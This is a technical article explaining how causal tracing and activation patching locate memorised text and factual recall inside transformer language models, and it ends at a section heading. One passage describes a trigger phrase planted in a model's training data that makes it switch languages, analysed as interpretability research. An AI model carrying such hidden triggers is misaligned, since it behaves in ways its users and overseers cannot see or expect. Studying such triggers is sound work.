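# Locating memorised sequences in language models with causal tracing

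## What it means to locate memorised text in a transformer

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model carry a given piece of information to the output. The experimenter damages part of a prompt, restores single states from an undamaged run, and measures how much of the original prediction returns. Researchers first used the method on facts, such as the city where a monument stands. They have since applied it, along with related methods, to text that a model repeats word for word from its training data, ranging from short strings such as the digits of pi to whole paragraphs. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point to the consequences of such repetition for privacy and copyright.

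Locating memorised text requires access to a model's internals and many runs of the model, and most studies use small open models. The two that recur below are GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12.

### Tokens, and a prompt made of digits

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It repeatedly finds the adjacent pair of tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. New text is tokenised by applying the same merges in the same order.

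The chunks therefore reflect frequency and often make little sense to a reader. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives the example of "Thing", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits into "T" and "hing". According to Singh and Strouse, GPT-3's tokeniser may likewise have a single token for the number 710 but none for 711.

GPT-2 splits the prompt "3.1415926535" into several tokens, including "159" and "265". Knowing facts about the number 159, such as that it is odd or that it is three times 53, gives no reason to expect 265 next. The only ways to predict it are to calculate pi or to have seen the string before. This makes the prompt a convenient example of what researchers call a regurgitation prompt, which a model completes by repeating a very common string.

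The split depends on the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three from the left, so the decimals of the same prompt become 141, 592, 653 and 5. The first two generations of Llama give every digit its own token. Both schemes remain in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the single-digit models, and newer Llama versions among those with a token for every number of up to three digits. A finding about the token "159" in GPT-2 XL has no exact counterpart in these models, because none of them puts exactly those three digits of pi in one token.

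### How information travels through the layers

The model first turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer in turn then updates the vector at every token position. A layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which many papers call a feed-forward network. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but through which all layers exchange information.

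In notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving out a normalisation step, the vector at position *i* after layer *l* is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \ldots, x_i^{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ stands for the sum of the first two terms. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding. This yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

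The attention block has several heads, 12 per layer in GPT-Neo 125M. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms the result and adds it to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's.

An MLP block processes the vector at each position separately and moves no information between positions. Researchers often describe it as a store of associations, which Ferrando and colleagues explain in terms of its two weight matrices. Each column of the first matrix acts as a pattern detector, and when its pattern is present, the block adds the corresponding row of the second matrix to the residual stream. A detector for "the digits of pi so far" paired with a row that favours the next chunk would be a very simple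 form of memory. Whether models store strings in anything like this form is an empirical question.

In the equation, position *i* draws only on positions 1 to *i*, and each layer draws only on the layers below it. Information in a model of this type, a decoder, can therefore pass only to later positions and higher layers. If an experimenter scrambles "159" in the pi prompt, the states at "3" and at the decimal point do not change. The effect starts at the position of "159", moves up through the layers there, and can spread at any layer to "265" and the tokens after it.

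Undamaged information has to take the same routes. The model predicts the next chunk from the final position alone, so if "159" affects that prediction, at least one attention head must carry its contribution there, either directly or through a token in between. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers, and so no attention, can only use the present token to predict the next one. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but the model would do poorly at continuing pi, since the last few digits of the prompt also appear in dates, prices and telephone numbers.

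*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. This makes tracing possible, because replacing the vector at one position after one layer replaces everything that position has accumulated so far.

### Three ways to get the next token right

A model may complete a prompt correctly by recalling a fact about a subject. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should be completed with "Paris", and so should many other wordings of the same question, because the answer depends on the link between the tower and the city. The continuation of the pi prompt, 8979, depends instead on one exact string, and there is no subject to recall a fact about.

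A model can complete a third group of prompts by computation, without recalling a fact or a stored string. After "1, 2, 3, 4," it can arrive at 5 by continuing the pattern, and it can add two numbers that have never appeared next to each other in any document. There is decent evidence that models do compute in such cases. Singh and Strouse gave a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers. When the sum was longer than either number, the model answered only 8.25 per cent correctly, but in nearly all its errors the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Singh and Strouse take this regularity as a sign of some underlying algorithm, since loose matching to similar sums in the training data would be unlikely to produce it.

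Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. From the residual stream at a number's last token, they could read all its digits correctly in 91 per cent of cases, averaged over layer 3 and above, while reading the whole value directly succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. They then altered the stream at layer 3 to shift one digit by five. The model's output changed exactly as intended in only 10 to 15 per cent of trials, though about half came close, so the dig ​representations have some causal role and probably share it with other representations. Adding numbers depends on their digits, but reciting pi does not, because "159" could be any arbitrary symbol as long as "265" follows it.

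The output alone does not show which of these processes produced it. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 appears verbatim in many documents, and the sentence about the Eiffel Tower very likely does too, so a model could recite either from memory. A model can also copy text from its prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, and it reproduced training text and unseen text at equal rates. They also tried a published procedure that searches for a short prompt that elicits a target sentence. On Llama 2 13B, the procedure elicited a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ends.

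A language model can complete a passage exactly without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its cutoff, and gave the base model 50 tokens of each. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. It did the same for 1.84 per cent of the later passages, a false-positive rate about a quarter as high. With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the second rate rests on a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

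In prose, the length of the reproduced text distinguishes memorisation from a good guess. The digits of pi are a short string, so the evidence for memorisation is instead that nothing in the prompt makes the next chunk likely. A model that treated all three-digit chunks alike would pick the right one about once in a thousand attempts. A model could in principle calculate the digits, but it should then be able to continue well past those that people commonly write down.

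### When a passage counts as memorised

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the usual definition of memorised text. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) when prompted with some *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that most studies set *k* between 30 and 50.

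In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) count a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. They tested GPT-Neo 125M on 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each from the Pile, the public collection of English text and code on which it was trained. They scored each paragraph by exact match, the number of generated tokens that agree with the training text before the first mismatch. Of these paragraphs, 442 scored the full 50, and 12,422 scored 10 or less and served as the non-memorised set. Only 586 fell in between, so the cut-off at 50 is less arbitrary than it might seem.

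Exact match counts the tokens the model gets right before its first error. If the model gets only the third token of a 50-token continuation wrong, the exact match is 2. The memorisation score that some other studies use is the share of tokens in the whole continuation that match, which would be 0.98 for the same output.

Greedy decoding makes the test stricter, since a match fails if even one correct token ranks second. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) calls this yes-or-no view brittle for that reason, and recent work often uses the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The two measures can differ considerably. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the continuation exactly, but random sampling would produce it only about once in 200 attempts.

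A model may have memorised a passage even if it fails to produce it. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author to set their threshold for memorisation. They found evidence of memorisation for 68.5 per cent of the text, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to emerge word for word within 100,000 queries. Experiments on exact-match passages therefore concern the most firmly memorised text, and their results need not hold for the rest. Exact match does give experimenters a definite string, whose loss they can count token by token.

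### States and weights

Locating a passage that has passed the test can mean finding its retrieval sites or its storage sites. Retrieval sites are the internal states that the information passes through during a run, and storage sites are the weights that hold it between runs. States exist only while the model processes a prompt, and they differ from one prompt to another. For example, GPT-2 XL produces 288 layer outputs for a six-token prompt, one for each token at each of its 48 layers. The weights stay the same for every prompt, and all token positions share them.

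Causal tracing acts on states, so it bears directly on retrieval, but its implications for storage are much less certain. Suppose an experimenter damages "159" in the pi prompt, restores the clean state at that position after layer 10, and sees the right digits return. The restored vector evidently contained what the later layers needed, but this result fits two explanations. The vector may have supplied only the identity of the token, which was there from the embedding onwards, while the weights that link it to the rest of pi are in later layers. Alternatively, those weights could be in layer 10 or earlier, so that the vector already held the product of the lookup.

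Stoehr and colleagues use different methods for each question. To learn when in a passage the model draws on memorised information, they replaced single tokens in the opening and observed how the continuation changed. To learn where the information might be stored, they calculated how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on the memorised text. This calculation identifies candidate weights, which they tested by retraining only the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent to see whether the model stopped reproducing the passages.

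## How a causal trace is computed

Causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and any internal state can be the mediator. An experimenter can run the same prompt under any combination of conditions, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

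Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In their example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", "she" falls to 2.4 per cent and "he" rises to 31.5 per cent. To measure how much of this change passes through one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it takes for "man". They used the same approach on attention heads, with sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, altering ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as altering all of them.

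*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to factual recall in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and named it causal tracing. Many later papers use the broader term activation patching, which covers any replacement of a state in one run with the corresponding state from another.

### The three runs

In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the original prompt and saves the residual stream vector at every position after every layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter damages the embeddings of one or more tokens, then lets the model continue as normal. The patched run starts from the same damaged input, but at one position *i* and after one layer *l* the experimenter replaces the model's vector with the saved clean one. The model then continues as normal from one restored vector and many damaged ones. The experimenter repeats the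 patched run for every other combination of position and layer.

Let *o* be the token that the model should predict. Meng and colleagues define the total effect of the damage and the indirect effect of one state as

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\mathrm{clean}}(o) - P_{\mathrm{corr}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{\mathrm{patch}(i,l)}(o) - P_{\mathrm{corr}}(o)$$

Dividing one by the other gives the recovery, the share of the gap that the patch closes:

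$$R(i,l) = \frac{\mathrm{IE}(i,l)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" lowers the probability to about 0.1, so the total effect is 0.83. Suppose restoring one state raises the probability to 0.7. The indirect effect is then 0.6, and the recovery is 0.6 / 0.83, or 0.72. Recovery is negative if restoring a state makes the right answer less likely than it was with the noise alone, and it can slightly exceed 1.

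Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gave the right token an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.47 per cent in the corrupted run. The most effective state before the final position had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points, just under half of the probability lost to corruption. When they picked the best layer for each prompt separately, restoring the state at the last token of the subject gained about 11 points on average. The peak evidently falls at different layers for different prompts, which an averaged trace hides.

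A full trace takes one clean run, one corrupted run and one patched run for each layer at each token position. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL therefore needs 480 patched runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the trace with ten random noise samples for each text, which would bring the total to about 4,800 patched runs for such a prompt and about 4.8 million for 1,000 prompts. A patch changes nothing in the layers below it, so an implementation can skip recomputing them, but the amount of computation still grows with the depth of the model and the length of the prompt.

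### What every trace must show

Some values in a trace follow from the architecture and would be the same in any model. If the experimenter has damaged only one token, restoring its vector at the input makes the patched run identical to the clean one. Restoring the final position's vector after the last layer also gives full recovery, because the prediction depends on that vector alone. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the second case.

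Other values are always zero. Positions before the damaged token have the same states in both runs, so restoring them changes nothing. The same is true of every undamaged position at the input. After the last layer, no attention head remains to carry information between positions, so restoring any position except the final one has no effect.

| Position | Recovery at the input | Recovery after the last layer |
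|---|---|---|
| Before the damaged token | 0 | 0 |
| The damaged token | 1 | 0 |
| Between the damaged token and the final one | 0 | 0 |
| The final token | 0 | 1 |

Recovery at the damaged token must therefore fall from 1 to 0 up through the layers, while recovery at the final token must rise from 0 to 1. This happens in any model whose prediction depends on the damaged token, wherever its weights store the answer, so the pattern alone is not a finding. The experiment can show at which layers the effect passes from one position to the other (here called the transition layers), whether the change is sudden or gradual, and whether any position in between relays the information.

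When the damage covers several tokens, restoring one of them at the input may achieve little. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found this in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. Its developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase in the training data that makes the model switch from English to French. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only the last position of the phrase, recovery rose in an S-shaped curve, mostly between layers 3 and 7. As a control they restored all nine positions, and recovery was about 100 per cent from layer 0. The control rules out damage elsewhere, so the curve shows at which layers information from the nine tokens reached the last one.

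Recovery shows how far the information has travelled, but not whether the restored vector holds only the token's identity or already includes the result of a lookup. Meng and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases with a modified trace. They restored a state as before, but fixed the outputs of the MLP blocks at that position to their values from the corrupted run. If a state recovers the prediction in the ordinary trace but not in the modified one, it still needed processing by the MLP blocks above it. This gives a better idea of where the processing takes place, but doesn't directly measure the role of individual weights.

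### Ways of damaging a token

Meng and colleagues damaged the subject by adding random numbers to its embeddings, drawn from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. This method works for any prompt and needs no second sentence. They found that the total effect was too small to trace when the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings. Uniform noise within three standard deviations worked but had smaller effects, and noise matched to the mean and covariance of the embeddings also worked. The traces were much the same when they also damaged the token after the subject.

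Noise this strong gives the model inputs well outside those it was trained on. If the spread is similar in all 1,600 coordinates, a noised vector lies about three times as far from the average embedding as a real token's embedding does. The main alternative is to replace the tokens with similar ones, for instance "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The new prompt is ordinary text with its own answer, "Rome", but both versions must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

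The choice of swap also determines which states the trace identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre identifies the states that deal with the landmark, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" identifies those that determine which fact about the landmark the model should give. A component that does the same thing for both prompts in a pair, such as one that favours place names in general, has no effect in either trace.

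Adding noise to the embedding of "159" in the pi prompt removes both the identity of the chunk and the information that there was a number at that position, so a trace would mix the two. Replacing it with a random word from the vocabulary has a similar drawback, although the word's embedding is at least one the model was trained with. Swapping "159" for another three-digit token leaves a plausible decimal number, so the trace should mostly reflect which digits were there.

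Swapping digits is difficult because a number that starts like pi and then departs from it has no established continuation to compare with 8979, whereas "The Colosseum is in" has a right answer. The model may also recognise pi from the undamaged chunks, which would make the total effect small and the recovery unreliable. This can happen with noise too, and the experiment on pi described below used noise about five times as strong as the original setting.

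In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swaps in several tasks. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length with different answers, and used each prompt in a pair as the damaged version of the other. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0 per cent on these prompts. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swaps. Over a range of window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

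To find the cause of the difference, Zhang and Nanda also studied a task that other researchers had already analysed in detail in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, attend to the right name from the end of the sentence and copy it. On 500 clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before but attended to "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

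The damage from noise was also harder to repair. Restoring the clean values of another group of heads, which normally direct the name movers' attention, gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise probably disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information, though they call their evidence tentative.

Noise does not always exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda gave addition and subtraction problems to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and replaced two numbers with random ones from the same range. This produced a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

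Zhang and Nanda also tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. They either replaced "45" with "01" or added noise to it, and measured the effect of restoring each attention head. Using swaps, they found four heads that earlier studies had found by more elaborate means. Using noise, they found only two of the four on the same metric, along with several others that looked like false alarms. These are the closest tests to a damaged chunk of pi, and swaps worked better in them, but in both tasks the model computes something about the numbers rather than reciting a memorised string.

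### Choosing a metric

Recovery as defined above uses the probability of the right token. Many researchers use logits instead, the scores that go into the softmax. The logit difference compares the right answer *r* with a chosen wrong answer *r′*:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the wrong answer could be "Rome". Recovery then has the same form as before, with logit differences in place of probabilities:

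$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{patch}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corr}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corr}}}$$

The two metrics can give different results for the same patch. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" share all the probability, and "Paris" has 0.93 in the clean run, 0.001 in the corrupted run and 0.1 in the patched run. Recovery is 0.11 by probability but 0.50 by logit difference. The results differ because logits depend almost linearly on the residual stream, whereas probabilities depend on it exponentially. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

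The choice of metric affects where the transition layers appear to be. Heimersheim and Nanda traced the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, using several metrics. A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a sudden jump in probability. The log probability levelled off after that layer because "Paris" was already the model's top choice and could gain little more. The rank of "Paris" changed abruptly around layer 15 and hardly changed elsewhere. A sharp transition in a plot of probabilities may therefore come from a gradual process in the model.

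The metric also affects which positions look important. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the subject and added up the effects over all layers. After a swap, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times as much by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had more effect in total than the last one by logit difference.

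Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that do this in the task with John and Mary. After a swap, the average probability of the right name was 0.03, so restoring either head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring one of them lowered it by 0.022, which was too small a drop to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection. They could detect both heads using logit difference.

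Dividing by a very small probability causes the opposite problem. A metric from an earlier study of arithmetic divides the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. When Zhang and Nanda used this metric with swaps, they got extremely high peaks, which they attributed to the denominator often being close to zero.

The logit difference can be misleading too. A damaged prompt usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely disrupts the model lowers that logit and looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits and calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with the runs.

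For a memorised string without an obvious wrong answer, the log-probability of the right token is a reasonable choice, although it flattens once the model is confident. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole clean distribution with another distribution *P* over every token *t* in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t} P_{\mathrm{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\mathrm{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

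A successful patch reduces this divergence. Computing it does not require a wrong answer, and Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable metric for finding circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. But it also responds to changes unrelated to the memorised token, such as a shift of probability between two unlikely words.

### Single layers and windows

So far the restored state has mostly been the whole residual stream vector at one position. To find out which blocks matter, researchers instead restore the output of a single MLP or attention block. That output is only one of the 96 that GPT-2 XL adds to the residual stream at each position, and Meng and colleagues found that restoring them one at a time generally had a negligible effect.

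They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. A peak at layer 17 represents layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model, and does not single out layer 17. The plot would be smooth across neighbouring layers even if only one of them produced the whole effect.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether restoring a window of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL jointly has a larger effect than restoring each block separately and summing the effects. Like Meng and colleagues, they used noise as the damage and probability as the metric. The joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. With other metrics and types of damage, the joint peak was typically at least 20 per cent higher.

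Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible reasons for the extra effect of restoring a window of layers. The layers may carry out a computation together that no single layer could do alone, in which case the extra effect is real. Alternatively, holding several blocks to their clean values may stop damaged information from entering the residual stream through any of them, which would make the window look more important than its layers are in normal operation. They advise trying single layers first, and windows only if the individual effects are small.

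Restoring one block among damaged ones can also produce negative values that are easy to misread. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring the MLP output of any single layer from 5 to 30 made the switch to French less likely, usually by 5 to 20 per cent of the gap. The clean output of a middle layer fits the clean states around it, but the patched run puts it among corrupted ones, so they do not conclude that those blocks suppress French. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists this mismatch among the main weaknesses of patching and recommends restoring unrelated states as a control.

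### Putting damage into a clean run

An experimenter can also run the procedure in reverse, by running the model on the clean prompt and replacing one state with its value from the corrupted run. If the model no longer makes the original prediction, the prediction depended on that state. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a clean state is enough to recover the prediction in an otherwise corrupted run. Papers often call the reverse procedure "noising" and restoration "denoising", even when the corruption is a swapped token rather than added noise.

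*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses the reverse procedure to search for circuits. The method starts at the output, overwrites each incoming connection with a corrupted value, keeps the connections where this changes the output, and works backwards from them. Vig and colleagues similarly measure the indirect effect by putting a state from the altered prompt into a run on the original one.

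Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show why restoring a component in a corrupted run and damaging it in a clean run can give different results. Two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which is the only one connected to the output. Corrupting the prompt disables both A and B. If C needs both inputs (an AND arrangement), restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still disabled, but damaging A in a clean run breaks the prediction. If C needs only one (an OR arrangement), restoring A in the corrupted run fully recovers the prediction, but damaging A in a clean run has no effect because B still works.

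| Arrangement | Restoring only A in a corrupted run | Damaging only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No recovery | Prediction lost |
| C needs A or B | Full recovery | No change |

An experimenter who uses only causal tracing would miss both A and B in the AND arrangement and conclude that C alone matters. One who uses only the reverse procedure would make the same mistake in the OR arrangement.

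Heimersheim and Nanda's toy model of the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize" is closer to memorised text. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the experimenter replaces both words with random ones, restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the prediction, but restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" is not. In the reverse test, with the original words in place, damaging any of the three breaks the prediction, so this test identifies the whole mechanism.

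Restoring the neuron's clean output recovers the prediction, but this doesn't show that the neuron produces the prediction alone, because its clean output already reflects the clean head and both clean words. Similarly, restoring a single residual stream vector from a late layer can recover the prediction because that vector already includes the results of earlier components.

OR arrangements also occur in real models. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads that normally contribute little partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The reverse procedure would then show only the remaining 30 per cent, making the disabled head look much less important than it is.

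A memorised string could involve either arrangement. If the model continues pi only when it has read "159" followed by "265", restoring one of two damaged chunks will not help. If either chunk is enough, restoring one will recover the digits, and damaging one in a clean run will have little effect. Running the experiment in both directions would distinguish these possibilities. Kulumba and colleagues did this for their Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B. Restoring the last position recovered the French output once the early layers had combined the tokens there. Corrupting that position at any layer of a clean run removed the French output, so the information evidently reached the output only through that position.

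### Estimating a trace from gradients

A few hundred runs are manageable for one short prompt in a small model, but patching finer components becomes impractical. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each MLP block, so patching each of them at each position of a ten-token prompt would take about three million runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed an approximation that uses gradients, which measure how much a very small change in each internal state would change the output.

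Let *M* be the chosen metric, such as the logit difference, and let *h* be the state that the experimenter would patch. Attribution patching estimates the effect of restoring it as

$$\Delta M \approx \left(h_{\mathrm{clean}} - h_{\mathrm{corr}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right|_{\mathrm{corr}}$$

The estimate for each state is the difference between its clean and corrupted values, multiplied by the gradient in the corrupted run. One backward pass gives the gradients for all states. Syed, Rager and Conmy note in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the estimates take two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many components there are.

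The formula treats the model as linear between the corrupted state and the clean one. This is exact for very small changes, but a patch is usually a large change, and the error grows roughly with the square of its size. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a quadratic term and a smaller remainder. It uses attribution patching to screen all components, flags those whose estimates look unreliable, and calculates the quadratic term only for them.

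Attention is a frequent source of error in attribution patching. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two types of case in which the method misses components that matter, one of which is when the softmax inside an attention head is saturated. Suppose a head gives a position a weight of 0.001, and a patch raises that position's score by 7. The actual weight rises to about 0.52, but the linear estimate predicts only 0.008, because the gradient at the original weight is also about 0.001. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the layers above.

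*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a reason to think the saturation problem matters less for a basic causal trace. It calculates that a small attention weight *α* becomes large only when the score changes by about log(1/*α*), and reports that swapping a whole state does not change scores that much. In its measurements, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 0.90 of the effect of whole-state patching. The problem should therefore be most serious when patching the inputs of individual heads.

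The approximation can also fail in whole-layer experiments. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots using images and written instructions, and found a correlation of only 0.089, which was not statistically significant. For one type of altered instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative one. For the other types, the estimates were reasonably good in the early layers but increasingly too small in the later ones. Robot control differs greatly from reciting text, so the result mainly shows that the approximation's accuracy has to be checked for each model.

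Kramár and colleagues recommend filtering components with attribution patching, then using exact patching on those that score highly. To estimate what the filter has missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and check whether any group has a large effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) examines whether measuring the errors exactly on some components or prompts can improve the estimates for others, after accounting for the extra computation.

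The linear approximation is simpler to check when only one token is damaged. Restoring that token at the input must give a recovery of exactly 1, so an estimate of 0.4 there would show that the approximation is poor for that prompt, without any further runs.

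## Where factual recall happens

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a named subject. On their project's website, they distinguish this from repeating words by rote, because knowledge of a fact carries over to other contexts. Their results therefore concern prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and may not hold for memorised strings.

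### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

To find facts that the model could recall, Meng and colleagues used it to continue prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements they had compiled. They kept the texts whose continuation gave the right answer before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of them. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right token by 18.6 percentage points on average. The table shows the recovery from restoring different states, which is the average gain in probability divided by 18.6.

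| Restored from the clean run | Position | Average gain (points) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream vector after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 | 0.47 |
| MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Attention outputs of layers 28 to 37 | Final token | 8.0 | 0.43 |

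Causal tracing points to two sites for factual recall. The late site is at the final token in the upper layers, where attention has most of the effect. The architecture guarantees some effect there, and Meng and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They discovered the early site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring MLP outputs had about four times the effect of restoring attention outputs. The size of this MLP peak depends on how the subject is corrupted. It almost disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise.

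The averages hide variation here too. Restoring the best window of ten MLP outputs for each text brought the right token's probability to 23.6 per cent on average, close to the 27.0 per cent in the clean run, although choosing the best of many windows inflates this figure somewhat.

The decisive token also varies between facts. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For a question about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the word "Electric" made no difference to the model's answer. For a question about where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than knowledge of her life. A sample of correctly completed prompts can evidently include lucky guesses, and their traces are included in the average.

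Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 44. The early MLP site also appeared in the smaller GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, although it peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token stood out more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers may have to process the subject's name within a layer or two.

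### Cutting off MLP or attention blocks

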